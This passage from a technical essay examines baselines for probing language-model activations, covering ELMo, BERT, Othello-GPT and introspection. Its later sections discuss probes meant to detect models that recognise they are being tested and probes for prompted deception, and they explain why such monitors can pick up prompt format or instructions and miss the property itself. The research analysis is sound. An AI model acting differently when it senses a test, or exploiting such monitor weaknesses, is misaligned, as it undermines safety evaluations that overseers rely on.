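B has the larger area, but A is better for anyone willing to use a more complex probe. *Pareto Probing* therefore advises showing the curves along with the area.

For linear probes, the paper measures complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). For multilayer probes, it measures complexity by the probe's accuracy on the training set after shuffling the labels token by token, which a control task does not do.

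On part-of-speech tagging, fastText and one-hot vectors surprisingly beat BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. The paper attributes this to the task. A dictionary that returns labels from the training set already gets 72% to 87% of tags right in the five languages tested, so the task can reveal little about what else BERT encodes.

On full dependency parsing, where the probe has to recover a sentence's whole tree, BERT came out ahead in four of the five languages. These are the hypervolumes, with shuffled-label accuracy as the measure of complexity:

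| Language | One-hot | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Marathi, the exception, has a treebank with only about 3,000 training words.

The method still requires a measure of complexity, and any measure can favor some representations over others. The nuclear norm depends on scale. If every vector becomes ten times longer, a probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size, so it will look ten times simpler. The paper also trained the one-hot vectors together with the probe, but its penalty covers only the probe's weight matrix. Much of the learning could then happen in the vectors, where it doesn't count as complexity, which may partly explain why they did so well.

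Shuffled labels have a different bias. All tokens of "the" share one fastText vector, so no probe can fit different random tags for them. Even a huge probe on fastText will therefore look fairly simple by this measure. BERT doesn't have this limit because it gives each token its own vector. If the bias also applies to parsing, it puts BERT at a disadvantage, which makes BERT's lead there more convincing.

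Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, offer a more principled way to increase complexity in steps. They prove that, under certain conditions, two models with identical output scores have final-layer vectors related by an invertible linear map plus a shift (an affine transformation). They argue that a property shouldn't become readable or unreadable just because the coordinates change in this way. If the possible probe scores must also form a linear space of finite dimension, the only families that qualify are the polynomials up to a given degree. Linear probes have degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of coordinates.

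A full degree-2 probe on ELMo's 1,024 numbers would need over 500,000 weights for each tag, so Lee and Kondor use a smaller version that multiplies a few learned linear scores. On a multi-token agreement task, adding a single product raised AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 points over linear probes across several sizes of Pythia. The theorem is a weaker reason to avoid ordinary multilayer probes, because with a fixed number of hidden units they can also adapt to any affine change of coordinates. They fall outside the series only because adding two of them generally requires more units.

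### Matching the probe to the claim

To show that a property is present, a researcher should use the strongest probe available by training probes of many sizes, choosing the one with the lowest validation loss, and reporting how many bits it recovers on held-out data. The result is most informative when the representation may have lost information, such as when a single vector averages a whole sentence or an experimenter has erased a direction. A strong probe is even more important for showing that a property is absent, since a linear probe can miss information that a multilayer probe would find.

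Ease of extraction can be measured with a codelength or a curve of probe performance against complexity. Researchers who use a curve should start with a linear probe, run the same series of probes on word vectors, and state how they measure complexity. Barez and colleagues recommend interpreting the result cautiously if only the multilayer probes succeed. The useful range of probe sizes can also vary by language. Li and Subramani found that multilayer probes were usually no more selective than linear ones in English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, but in Turkish they were more selective for several model families, especially on lexemes.

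To test whether training created the property, the experimenter needs to run the same series of probes on the trained and untrained networks. Comparing the networks only with the strongest probe can hide the effect of training, as it did for ELMo's second layer. No probe of any size can show that the model uses the property, but a linear probe provides a direction that the experimenter can erase to test whether the model does.

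## Claims about grammar and sentiment that the baselines changed

Many early conclusions about what language models encode were based on probe accuracy alone. In the cases below, a baseline changed how that accuracy should be interpreted, although some of the baselines are themselves open to question.

### Which ELMo layer better represents parts of speech

By 2019, three groups had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang used a linear probe and their control task to test whether this means the first layer represents parts of speech better. Voita and Titov later measured codelengths for the same layers, using a probe with two hidden layers. The table gives their variational codelengths in kbits.

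| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real tags | 97.2 | 96.6 | Layer 1 |
| Accuracy on control tags | 71.2 | 65.2 | |
| Selectivity | 26.0 | 31.4 | Layer 2 |
| Codelength of real tags | 85 | 103 | Layer 1 |
| Codelength of control tags | 470 | 612 | |
| Control codelength minus real codelength | 385 | 509 | Layer 2 |

The measures give different results because selectivity and the codelength gap both rise when word identity becomes harder to decode. From layer 1 to layer 2, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real task and 6.0 points on the control task, so selectivity rises by 5.4 points. The real tags take 18 kbits more to encode and the control tags 142 kbits more, so the gap grows by 124 kbits. Layer 2 is slightly worse on the real task in both accuracy and codelength, and it scores higher on selectivity and the gap only because it is much worse on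 the control task.

Suppose an experimenter added noise to layer 1 that made it harder to tell which word a vector belonged to but left any general noun or verb signal intact. Control accuracy would drop sharply. Real accuracy would drop a little, since knowing the word helps with tagging. Selectivity would therefore rise, even though the layer's representation of parts of speech had not improved. Layer 2's higher selectivity shows that a probe has less opportunity to memorize words from it, which makes its 96.6% accuracy better evidence of something other than memorization, but it doesn't show that layer 2 represents parts of speech better than layer 1.

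Hewitt and Liang claim only that layer 1's higher accuracy may come from easier access to word identity, not that layer 2 is better. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing supports part of this explanation, since it roughly halved layer 1's lead on coarse tags. This leaves a weaker version of the original claim, that tags are somewhat easier to predict from layer 1, partly because the words are easier to identify there.

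Selectivity is more informative when a trained network is compared with an untrained one. With a linear probe, the untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's spelling vectors scored 96.3% on real tags and 75.7% on control tags. ELMo's first layer scored 0.9 points higher on real tags and 4.5 points lower on control tags. Making word identity harder to read could explain the drop on control tags but not the gain on real tags, so training must have made something else about the tags easier to read. The same argument applies to layer 2 with a linear probe, though the gain on real tags is only 0.3 points.

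#### Dependency edges

Hewitt and Liang also compared the layers on dependency edges. Each cell gives real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity.

| Representation | Bilinear probe | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 79.9 / 84.2 / −4.3 | 86.5 / 95.5 / −9.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 89.7 / 83.0 / 6.7 | 92.5 / 93.5 / −1.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 84.5 / 78.3 / 6.2 | 89.5 / 88.1 / 1.4 |

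They write that layer 2 is strikingly more selective with all their probes on both tasks. The bilinear probe is an exception, with a selectivity of 6.2 on layer 2 and 6.7 on layer 1. The difference of 0.5 is too small to show that layer 1 is more selective, because the same kind of probe on layer 1 scored 89.0% on real edges in one of their experiments and 89.7% in another. But layer 1 is 5.2 points more accurate with this probe, and the selectivity scores are no reason to discount that lead.

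Predicting dependency edges also separates trained from untrained networks much more clearly than predicting parts of speech. ELMo's layer 1 beats the untrained network by 0.9 points with a linear probe on parts of speech, and by 9.8 points with a bilinear probe on dependency edges, where its control accuracy is also slightly lower than the untrained network's. The dependency result is therefore better evidence about whether ELMo learned any grammar.

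### How much multilingual BERT adds to word vectors

Pimentel and colleagues probed multilingual BERT, a single network trained on text in many languages. They found that, on average across eleven languages, its vectors removed 88% of the uncertainty about a word's part of speech and 80% of the uncertainty about its dependency label. A dependency label names the relation between a word and its head, such as subject or object. The dependency probe received the vectors of both words, so it didn't have to find the head.

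Context-free fastText word vectors removed an average of 87% of the uncertainty about parts of speech and 75% of the uncertainty about dependency labels, so these figures are weaker evidence that BERT has learned a lot of syntax than they seem without a baseline. The table shows BERT's gain over fastText in bits. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows approximately how much of the uncertainty fastText leaves about dependency labels is removed by BERT.

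| Language | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency label | Gain as share of all label uncertainty | Share of fastText's remainder removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.55 | 12.2% | 55% |
| Korean | 0.27 | 0.36 | 8.7% | 47% |
| Indonesian | −0.03 | 0.36 | 8.6% | 32% |
| Urdu | 0.09 | 0.30 | 8.0% | 32% |
| Marathi | 0.14 | 0.26 | 6.5% | 16% |
| Telugu | −0.00 | 0.23 | 6.2% | 17% |
| Czech | 0.02 | 0.17 | 4.1% | 29% |
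| Basque | −0.06 | 0.13 | 3.1% | 17% |
| Finnish | −0.06 | 0.10 | 2.2% | 14% |
| Tamil | −0.11 | 0.06 | 1.6% | 5% |
| Turkish | −0.13 | 0.05 | 1.2% | 4% |

On parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and its margin in Czech was just 0.02 bits. The gain in Marathi is also uncertain because the test set has only 412 tokens. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a word's part of speech is not very ambiguous, so tagging is a poor test of the syntax in contextual vectors.

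Dependency labels depend more on context, and BERT did better than the baseline in all eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues still consider the gains modest and write that BERT contains at most 12% more information than the baseline. Their percentage is a share of all the uncertainty about the labels, including the part that the words alone resolve. In English, fastText leaves 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of what remains after fastText. Comparing the remaining uncertainty seems a fairer way to measure what context adds, although BERT looks no better by this measure in Turkish or Tamil.

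The measured gain also depends on which word vectors serve as the baseline. BERT beats one-hot vectors in every language on both tasks, by 6.9% to 31.4% of the total uncertainty on parts of speech and by 11.9% to 33.7% on dependency labels. FastText is a stronger baseline, with separate vectors for each language. A negative gain over fastText may therefore mean that a probe can use vectors from a single-language model more easily than vectors from a model shared by many languages.

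Given the baseline, the results on relations between words support a narrower claim than "BERT knows syntax". BERT makes these relations easier to predict than the two words alone do, by a large margin in English and Korean but only slightly in Turkish and Tamil. The part-of-speech results don't support any general claim about what BERT learned from context.

### Repeated items in edge-probing datasets

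In edge probing tests, the probe receives the vectors for one or two spans of a sentence and predicts a label, such as "person" for "Barack Obama". Trained and random encoders sometimes score almost the same on these tests. Voita and Titov found that accuracy on parts of speech, named entities and coreference was only about 2 points lower with a partly random ELMo than with the trained one. They took this as a reason to replace accuracy with codelength.

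Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argued that the fault lay largely in the test data. They examined 17 datasets covering 10 tasks and found that most of the test sets repeat many items from the training data. If "Google" is always labeled "organization" in both training and test data, a probe can label it correctly by memorizing it.

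They trained linear probes and probes with one hidden layer on the top layers of BERT and RoBERTa, then on randomly initialized copies of both. They tested each probe on the full test set and on a filtered version without the items that memorization could solve. The paper gives the filtered accuracies and the relative drop $d$ caused by filtering, from which the original accuracy follows:

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{full}} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{filtered}}}{1 - d}.$$

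These are the results for BERT and the probe with one hidden layer, with accuracy on the full set followed by accuracy on the filtered set:

| Task and dataset | Items removed | Trained BERT | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, OntoNotes | 98.1% | 97.3 → 83.0 | 79.9 → 28.0 |
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | 97.1% | 97.1 → 84.3 | 82.9 → 48.8 |
| Named entity, CoNLL-2003 | 86.9% | 96.9 → 86.6 | 85.0 → 57.3 |
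| Dependency edge, Penn Treebank | 68.0% | 90.1 → 86.7 | 82.2 → 80.1 |
| Dependency label, Penn Treebank | 62.2% | 93.1 → 86.9 | 65.2 → 44.1 |
| Semantic role, OntoNotes | 32.1% | 84.6 → 80.3 | 59.8 → 51.1 |
| Relation between phrases, SemEval | 3.4% | 65.5 → 65.0 | 26.1 → 26.0 |

Filtering lowered accuracy more for random encoders than for trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets, and the difference was large in eight of those. This is good evidence that probes on random encoders depend more on repeated items. Label imbalance hid the effect in one coreference dataset, where the answer was "no" for 78% of the test pairs. Accuracy there often rose after filtering, but when Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the two answers, it fell, and fell further for the random encoders.

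On the filtered sets, the trained encoders scored well above the random ones on most tasks. Dependency edges were an exception when the probe was linear. On the Penn Treebank, trained RoBERTa scored 63.9% and random RoBERTa 64.2%. On a dataset of difficult pronouns, a linear probe did no better than guessing with either trained or random BERT. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised the score for trained BERT to 59.9%, while random BERT stayed at 49.7%.

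#### Do the repeats explain the close scores?

The table weakens the paper's main argument, because random BERT was already 17 points behind trained BERT before any filtering. Voita and Titov used the same OntoNotes part-of-speech test set, with 212,121 items, and found only a 2-point gap between trained and random ELMo. Both experiments included repeated items, so repetition cannot fully explain the near tie between the ELMo models.

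A likely reason is that the random ELMo kept its trained spelling vectors, whereas Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomly initialized all of BERT. The models, probes and training procedures also differed. Filtering might still widen the gap for a random ELMo with trained word vectors, but Ray Choudhury and Kalra didn't test one.

The filter also has a problem, because the paper defines the removed items as those that appear in training with only one label, which can't be true of 97% of Penn Treebank test tokens. If it were, looking up those tokens' training labels would give at least 97% accuracy, but taggers that give each word its most common tag get only about 90%. The 97% figure is much closer to the share of tokens whose words occur in training at all. On the same test set, Voita and Titov's probe scored 96.3% on control tags, which is possible only if about that many tokens have words seen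 in training.

The filter may therefore have removed every word seen in training, or only those seen with the same tag. In the first case, the filtered test contains only new words. In the second, it also contains familiar words with unfamiliar tags, which a probe that only memorized each word's training tags would always get wrong. Both tests are hard for a random encoder because its vectors for new words have no learned resemblance to those for familiar ones. Testing trained embeddings with random layers on top would show how much of BERT's lead comes from its word vectors and how much from the layers above.

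Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether codelength is necessary for large datasets. They cite an approximation in which the cost of a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples is

$$K \approx \frac{p}{2}\log n.$$

Two probes of the same size trained on the same number of examples would then have the same model cost, whatever the encoder. But the approximation assumes that $n$ is large, and the relation dataset has only 8,000 training examples, fewer than the 14,592 weights in a linear probe that reads BERT's 768 numbers and chooses among 19 relations. Even when the model costs are equal, codelength reflects the probe's confidence in each label. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say their argument is not a general criticism of description-length probes.

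Their results mean that a high edge-probing score from a random encoder may reflect test items that also occurred in training, so experimenters should report accuracy separately for seen and unseen items. The results don't show that removing the repeated items would have been enough to distinguish trained from random ELMo without measuring codelength.

### BERT against 100 random networks

Researchers have often used probes to predict sentiment and parts of speech from BERT's layers, with accuracies well above chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks whether the same probes would do as well on BERT with random weights.

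The paper begins with a deliberately careless analysis of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. For each layer of a randomly initialized BERT, it averages the token vectors in each sentence and finds the principal components, the directions in which these averages vary most. Several components correlate with whether the review is positive, at $p < 0.05$. According to the paper, correcting for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations. A probe on the same random network also scores above chance. This result is less likely to be a fluke, because an average of random word vectors still depends on which words the sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" are informative about sentiment.

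The main experiment used 1,000 IMDb sentences and a linear probe on each layer, with ten-fold cross-validation. The trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly reinitialized networks. At the usual 0.05 level, this means at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained one at each layer.

The part-of-speech probes used individual tokens from 500 sentences in CoNLL-2003. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers did significantly better than the random networks. They beat the random networks by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. With only 100 random networks, even the middle layers could not have reached significance after a Bonferroni correction.

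The *Dead Salmons* paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of that information is available from the token embeddings and survives random layers, so a probe can read it from both the trained and random networks. The test measures what the trained network adds, so middle layers can pass and early layers fail even if a probe reads tags well from both groups of layers.

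The sentiment result needs similar caution, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. The trained network's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers, as we would expect if BERT gradually built up information about sentiment. Each probe was trained on about 900 sentences, each represented by 768 numbers. By Cover's theorem, a linear probe can fit nearly any labeling of that many points, so overfitting may have hidden the difference. Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing and found that both of ELMo's recurrent layers added sentiment information beyond that in its spelling vectors, although they studied a different network and used a different baseline.

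The part-of-speech result is harder to reconcile with other work. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also used a linear probe on BERT's top layer, and on the full Penn Treebank test it scored 96.8% when BERT's weights were trained and 66.0% when they were random. A 31-point gap should be easy to detect with 100 random networks. The smaller training set doesn't obviously explain the conflicting results, because Zhang and Bowman found that trained recurrent encoders outperform untrained ones most when labels are scarce.

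One possible explanation is that the random networks in the *Dead Salmons* paper kept BERT's trained embeddings, which would make them a much stronger baseline. The paper specifies this only for a separate experiment on geographic coordinates, and describes the networks here as random reinitializations of the model. If they did keep the embeddings, the top layer gave a linear probe little useful information for tagging beyond what the word vectors already contained. If they didn't, the two studies' results conflict on whether training made parts of speech easier to read from that layer. Repeating both experiments with each kind of random network, on the same sentences, would show which is the case.

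## Claims about world models, truth and test awareness

Researchers also use probes to argue that language models represent maps, board positions or whether a statement is true, or that they can tell when they are being tested. The labels for these probes often come from the experimenter's choice of prompts or datasets rather than from annotators. A feature as simple as prompt layout can then predict the label, and a baseline is useful only if it would reveal this.

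### Geographic coordinates

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes can predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on its name. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated one of their experiments on Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters. The input to the probes was the average activation over the tokens of each place name. The baseline was 100 copies of the model that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in the Transformer blocks.

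A probe on the embeddings alone, before any block had processed the name, explained nearly half of the variation in coordinates ($R^2$ of about 0.45). Random blocks lowered the $R^2$ to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained final layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond the geometry of its embeddings. For this to be true, the final layers have to score higher than the embeddings' 0.45, and a Z-score against networks with random blocks, which average 0.38, can't show that they do. If the random networks' scores have a standard deviation of 0.002, a Z-score of 25 puts the final layers at 0.43, which is still below the embeddings. If the standard deviation is 0.01, it puts them at 0.63. The paper describes the improvement over random blocks as slight.

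The claim that a linear probe can read geography from the model still holds, but the blocks contribute much less than a comparison with guessing suggests. The re-test also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation for part of the 0.45. Places whose names share a token, such as "San", tend to lie in the same few countries, so a probe could learn an average location for each token even from random embeddings. Randomizing the embeddings too would measure how much this adds to the score. Shuffling coordinates among places in the same country would show how much of the score comes from recognizing the country.

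### Board positions in Othello

Word vectors can carry much of what a model learns about places, but a single move isn't enough to work out the position on a game board. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs trapped in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer Transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, with one token for each playable square, without giving it the rules or the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

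Their probes predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. The table shows the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached on any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

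The linear probes could have achieved most of their accuracy just by detecting which squares were occupied. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the color of the others at random would have an error rate of about 23.5%. The best linear probe's error rate was only three percentage points lower, and Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board was nonlinear.

Adding a hidden layer to the probe lowered the error by 18.7 points on the network trained on random games, but by only 1.3 points on the untrained network. If the larger probe had learned the rules of Othello from its labels, it should have done better on the untrained network too. Random layers may make the list of moves harder to recover, but a difference of more than 23 points between the networks is strong evidence that training organized this information.

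Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023) then found a linear encoding in the same network by changing the labels. Their probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white. The best linear accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that a nonlinear probe reached on colors. They tested the probes on separate games, whereas Li and colleagues had split positions at random, so positions from one game could appear in both the training and test sets.

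Simple algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be $+1$ for one of my discs and $-1$ for one of yours, and let $s$ be $+1$ when the current player is black and $-1$ when the current player is white. With $+1$ for black, the color of a disc is

$$c = m \cdot s.$$

A linear probe can only add multiples of $m$ and $s$, and no such sum has the same sign as their product in all four cases. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe therefore probably combined separate signals into a category that the network may not represent, as Hewitt and Liang had warned a probe could. Its high score was still good evidence that the network tracks the board, and was misleading only about how the network does so.

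The untrained baseline in the second study is harder to trust. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on a randomly initialized network. Always guessing the most likely state of each square at each point in the game gets 61.8%, and Li and colleagues' linear probe got over 71% on their untrained network. A score close to one in three suggests that the probe learned nothing, perhaps because of a problem in its training.

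A sound baseline matters here because part of the new task is easy. A disc belongs to whoever placed it until a later move flips it, so a record of who played where is enough to get many labels right. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello-GPT with one layer. Properly testing the "mine" and "yours" probe on an untrained network would show how much of that success required training.

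Interventions provide evidence that doesn't depend on this baseline. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's directions to the activations to change the state of one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the intervention, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors. Adding a direction to change a disc's owner reduced the average to 0.10, so the network uses the board information. In the second half of a game, however, the correct moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network may also use shortcuts.

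Later work suggests that the finding isn't limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision.

### Locating a change in the activations

Comparison with an untrained network strengthened the original claim about Othello, but it weakens some evidence for introspection, a model's ability to report on its own processing. Researchers test this ability by altering a model's activations and asking it what changed.

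In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences. They added the same vector to the activations of every token in one sentence and asked the model which sentence they had altered. With a vector four times as long as a typical activation, added at the first layer, the released base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% expected from guessing.

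A linear probe on the last token's activation found the altered sentence 99.1% of the time. Before the network had any training, the probe found it 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. This gap makes a fluke unlikely and shows that a trace of the change can reach the last token without any learning. In three other random networks, the probe still found the altered sentence 21.5% of the time when 256 more tokens followed the list, compared with 10.9% when nothing had been added.

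Rubin and colleagues conclude that locating a change may be less demanding than it appears. After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe reached 98.3% while the model's answers were still at chance, so the model needs training to answer correctly. But it may be learning only to report a signal that is already easy to read, in which case its correct answers would be weaker evidence that it could explain its own reasoning.

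### Random directions and test awareness

A model that can recognize a test might behave differently during one, which would make safety evaluations less informative. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this ability in six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair shared a task, but one was framed as coming from a user and the other from an evaluator. The probe's direction was the average difference between the activations of the two versions, and its score for a prompt was the projection of the prompt's last activation onto that direction.

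Heidari and colleagues then used this score to separate 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, from 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Random directions scored about 0.5 at every layer. They take this as confirmation that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness.

However, random directions average 0.5 on any data. If a direction $v$ has an AUROC of $a$, then $-v$ ranks every pair of prompts the other way and has an AUROC of $1-a$. Both directions are equally likely to come up, so

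$$\mathbb{E}[\text{AUROC}] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[a + (1-a)] = \tfrac12,$$

even when a trained probe could separate the two sets perfectly. Only the spread around 0.5 depends on the data, and it can be tiny. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions with equal, independent normal variation, and the averages of the two sets lie six standard deviations apart. The best direction then has an AUROC above 0.9999. A typical random direction picks up only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, of the gap and has an AUROC of about 0.53 or 0.47.

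Beating random directions therefore shows that a probe detects some difference between MASK and WildChat prompts. As Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, the two sets also differ in topic, style and length, and a direction that tracked any of these could beat a random one. They argue that their direction is unlikely to do so because their 16 pairs hold style and content fixed. Their defense is reasonable because they didn't derive the direction from the datasets it separates.

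One of the paper's own results counts against the claim that its probe detects tests. Averaging the score over all the tokens of a prompt lowered the AUROC for Nemotron 49B to about 0.3 in the middle layers. The orientation that suited two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, was reversed for MASK. A probe that detected tests should separate all three benchmarks from ordinary conversation in the same direction.

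Random directions were more useful in the same study when Heidari and colleagues checked whether the probe's score predicts that a model will mention being tested. They used the absolute value of the correlation, so positive and negative values couldn't cancel. The probe's strongest correlation was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them a random direction gave a stronger one.

A random direction is different from a probe trained on a random projection. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compresses activations to 64 random features and trains a new probe on them. The compressed features can retain much of the original information, so the paper calls this a compression comparison and uses shuffled labels to test for chance.

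#### Matching the format

Devbunova (2026, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*) tested the rival explanation by varying format and context separately. Devbunova had another language model rewrite ordinary user prompts as benchmark questions, such as multiple-choice items, and used opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue, as evaluation prompts in a casual format. The usual training compares benchmark questions with user prompts, matched here for length. Paired training uses all four sets. The table shows how often linear probes on layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B classified each set as evaluation.

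| Prompts | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue lines from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the usual training, the probe's output tracked the format almost perfectly and did not respond to the context. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe responds to layout rather than formality. The study covers only one model, but it gives strong reason to doubt any test-awareness probe trained only on benchmarks and chats.

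Devbunova concludes that paired training taught the probe the underlying concept. The evidence for this is weaker, because the test prompts came from the same four sets as the training prompts. The probe could have learned to recognize each set and assign its label. It also classified none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although they are test prompts too. Jord Nguyen and colleagues found in 2025 that their probes consistently flagged safety benchmarks as tests, so two probes for the same property can give opposite results on the same kind of prompt.

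A control task could test whether the paired probe only recognizes datasets. The four sets can be divided into two pairs in three ways. One division follows context and another follows format. The third has no meaning, since it groups benchmark questions with ordinary user prompts, and MuTual lines with rewritten prompts. If a probe learns this third division just as well, its success on context shows only that it can tell the four sets apart. This test applies Hewitt and Liang's method to datasets instead of words. With more datasets, researchers could also test the probe on benchmarks and conversations entirely absent from its training.

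### Truth and the expected answer

Random directions need extra care as a baseline for unsupervised truth probes, which look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using labels. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a direction that gives opposite answers for a statement and its negation. This doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". If the experimenter picks the orientation that scores better, the random directions must have the same choice. When their accuracies are normally distributed around 50% with standard deviation $\sigma$, choosing the better orientation raises their average to

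$$0.5 + \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.5 + 0.8\,\sigma.$$

If the standard deviation were 10 points, random directions would average 58%, so a truth probe that scored 60% would be only slightly better.

Probes trained with labels can learn to detect something other than truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers a probe trained only on examples from contexts in which the model should answer truthfully. In every example, the true answer is also the answer the task calls for, so the probe may have learned to detect either one, and the training data cannot show which.

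Shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe reads the truth or the expected answer, because it breaks the link to both. The two readings differ only when the task calls for a lie. A probe that reads truth will then still pick the true answer, while one that reads the expected answer will pick the false one, and its AUROC will fall below 0.5. The paper cites an AUROC of 0.374 from an earlier study of prompted deception. A probe that is reliably wrong still carries information about the right answer, so a low score doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth.

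### Deception and the instruction to deceive

Deception probes have a similar problem, because experimenters usually get lies by telling the model to lie. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested four sizes of Gemma 3 on factual questions, with system prompts that asked for either honest or false answers. Linear probes on the last token of the response reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model.

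Kumar compared the probes with a classifier that used only word frequencies in the text. Its AUROC was about 0.56 for the smallest model and 0.48 for the largest, so the wording seems to do little to distinguish the two groups. But the classifier's input can't have included the system prompts, or it would have separated the groups easily. The model's last activation depends on the system prompt through attention, so the baseline doesn't rule out that the probe detects the instruction to lie.

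Another of Kumar's tests supports this possibility. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite being instructed to lie. The probe's AUROC was nearly the same for successful and failed lies, at 0.998 and 0.999 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.000 and 0.998 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar accepts that the probe detects the deceptive prompt and not whether the lie succeeded, and notes that it could be detecting either an intent to deceive or just the type of prompt.

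Kumar also rejects the idea that a single direction encodes deception, partly because probes limited to the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80. But the direction in which activations vary most isn't necessarily the one that best separates the classes, and the full linear probe, which also uses a single direction, was nearly perfect. The better evidence is that directions didn't transfer between datasets. In the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.147 on examples from MASK. A permutation test also found no significant subspace within any one dataset, but this concerns how the differences between honest and deceptive activations are spread out, not whether a probe can detect them.

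Successful transfer can be misleading too. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on Qwen 2.5 1.5B's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The probe therefore can't have relied on memorized facts, but the lies shared a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template's surface structure. Kumar tested probes across different ways of producing deception, and most transferred poorly.

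Training on random labels wouldn't reveal a giveaway like this. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, build probes to monitor language models for concepts such as ambition and envy. For one control, they randomize the training labels and test on the real ones, which should give chance accuracy whether the original probe detects the concept or a telltale word. Their more useful safeguard is to base both the positive and negative example in each pair on the structure of the same book passage, so that structure alone can't predict the label.

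A deception study could apply the same principle by giving every example the same instruction. Kumar's data allow this because the deceptive prompt produced many correct answers as well as many false ones. A probe trained to tell these apart couldn't rely on the system prompt. It might still learn which questions the model rarely answers falsely, so the experimenter would need both false and correct responses to each question, and would shuffle the labels within each question as a control.
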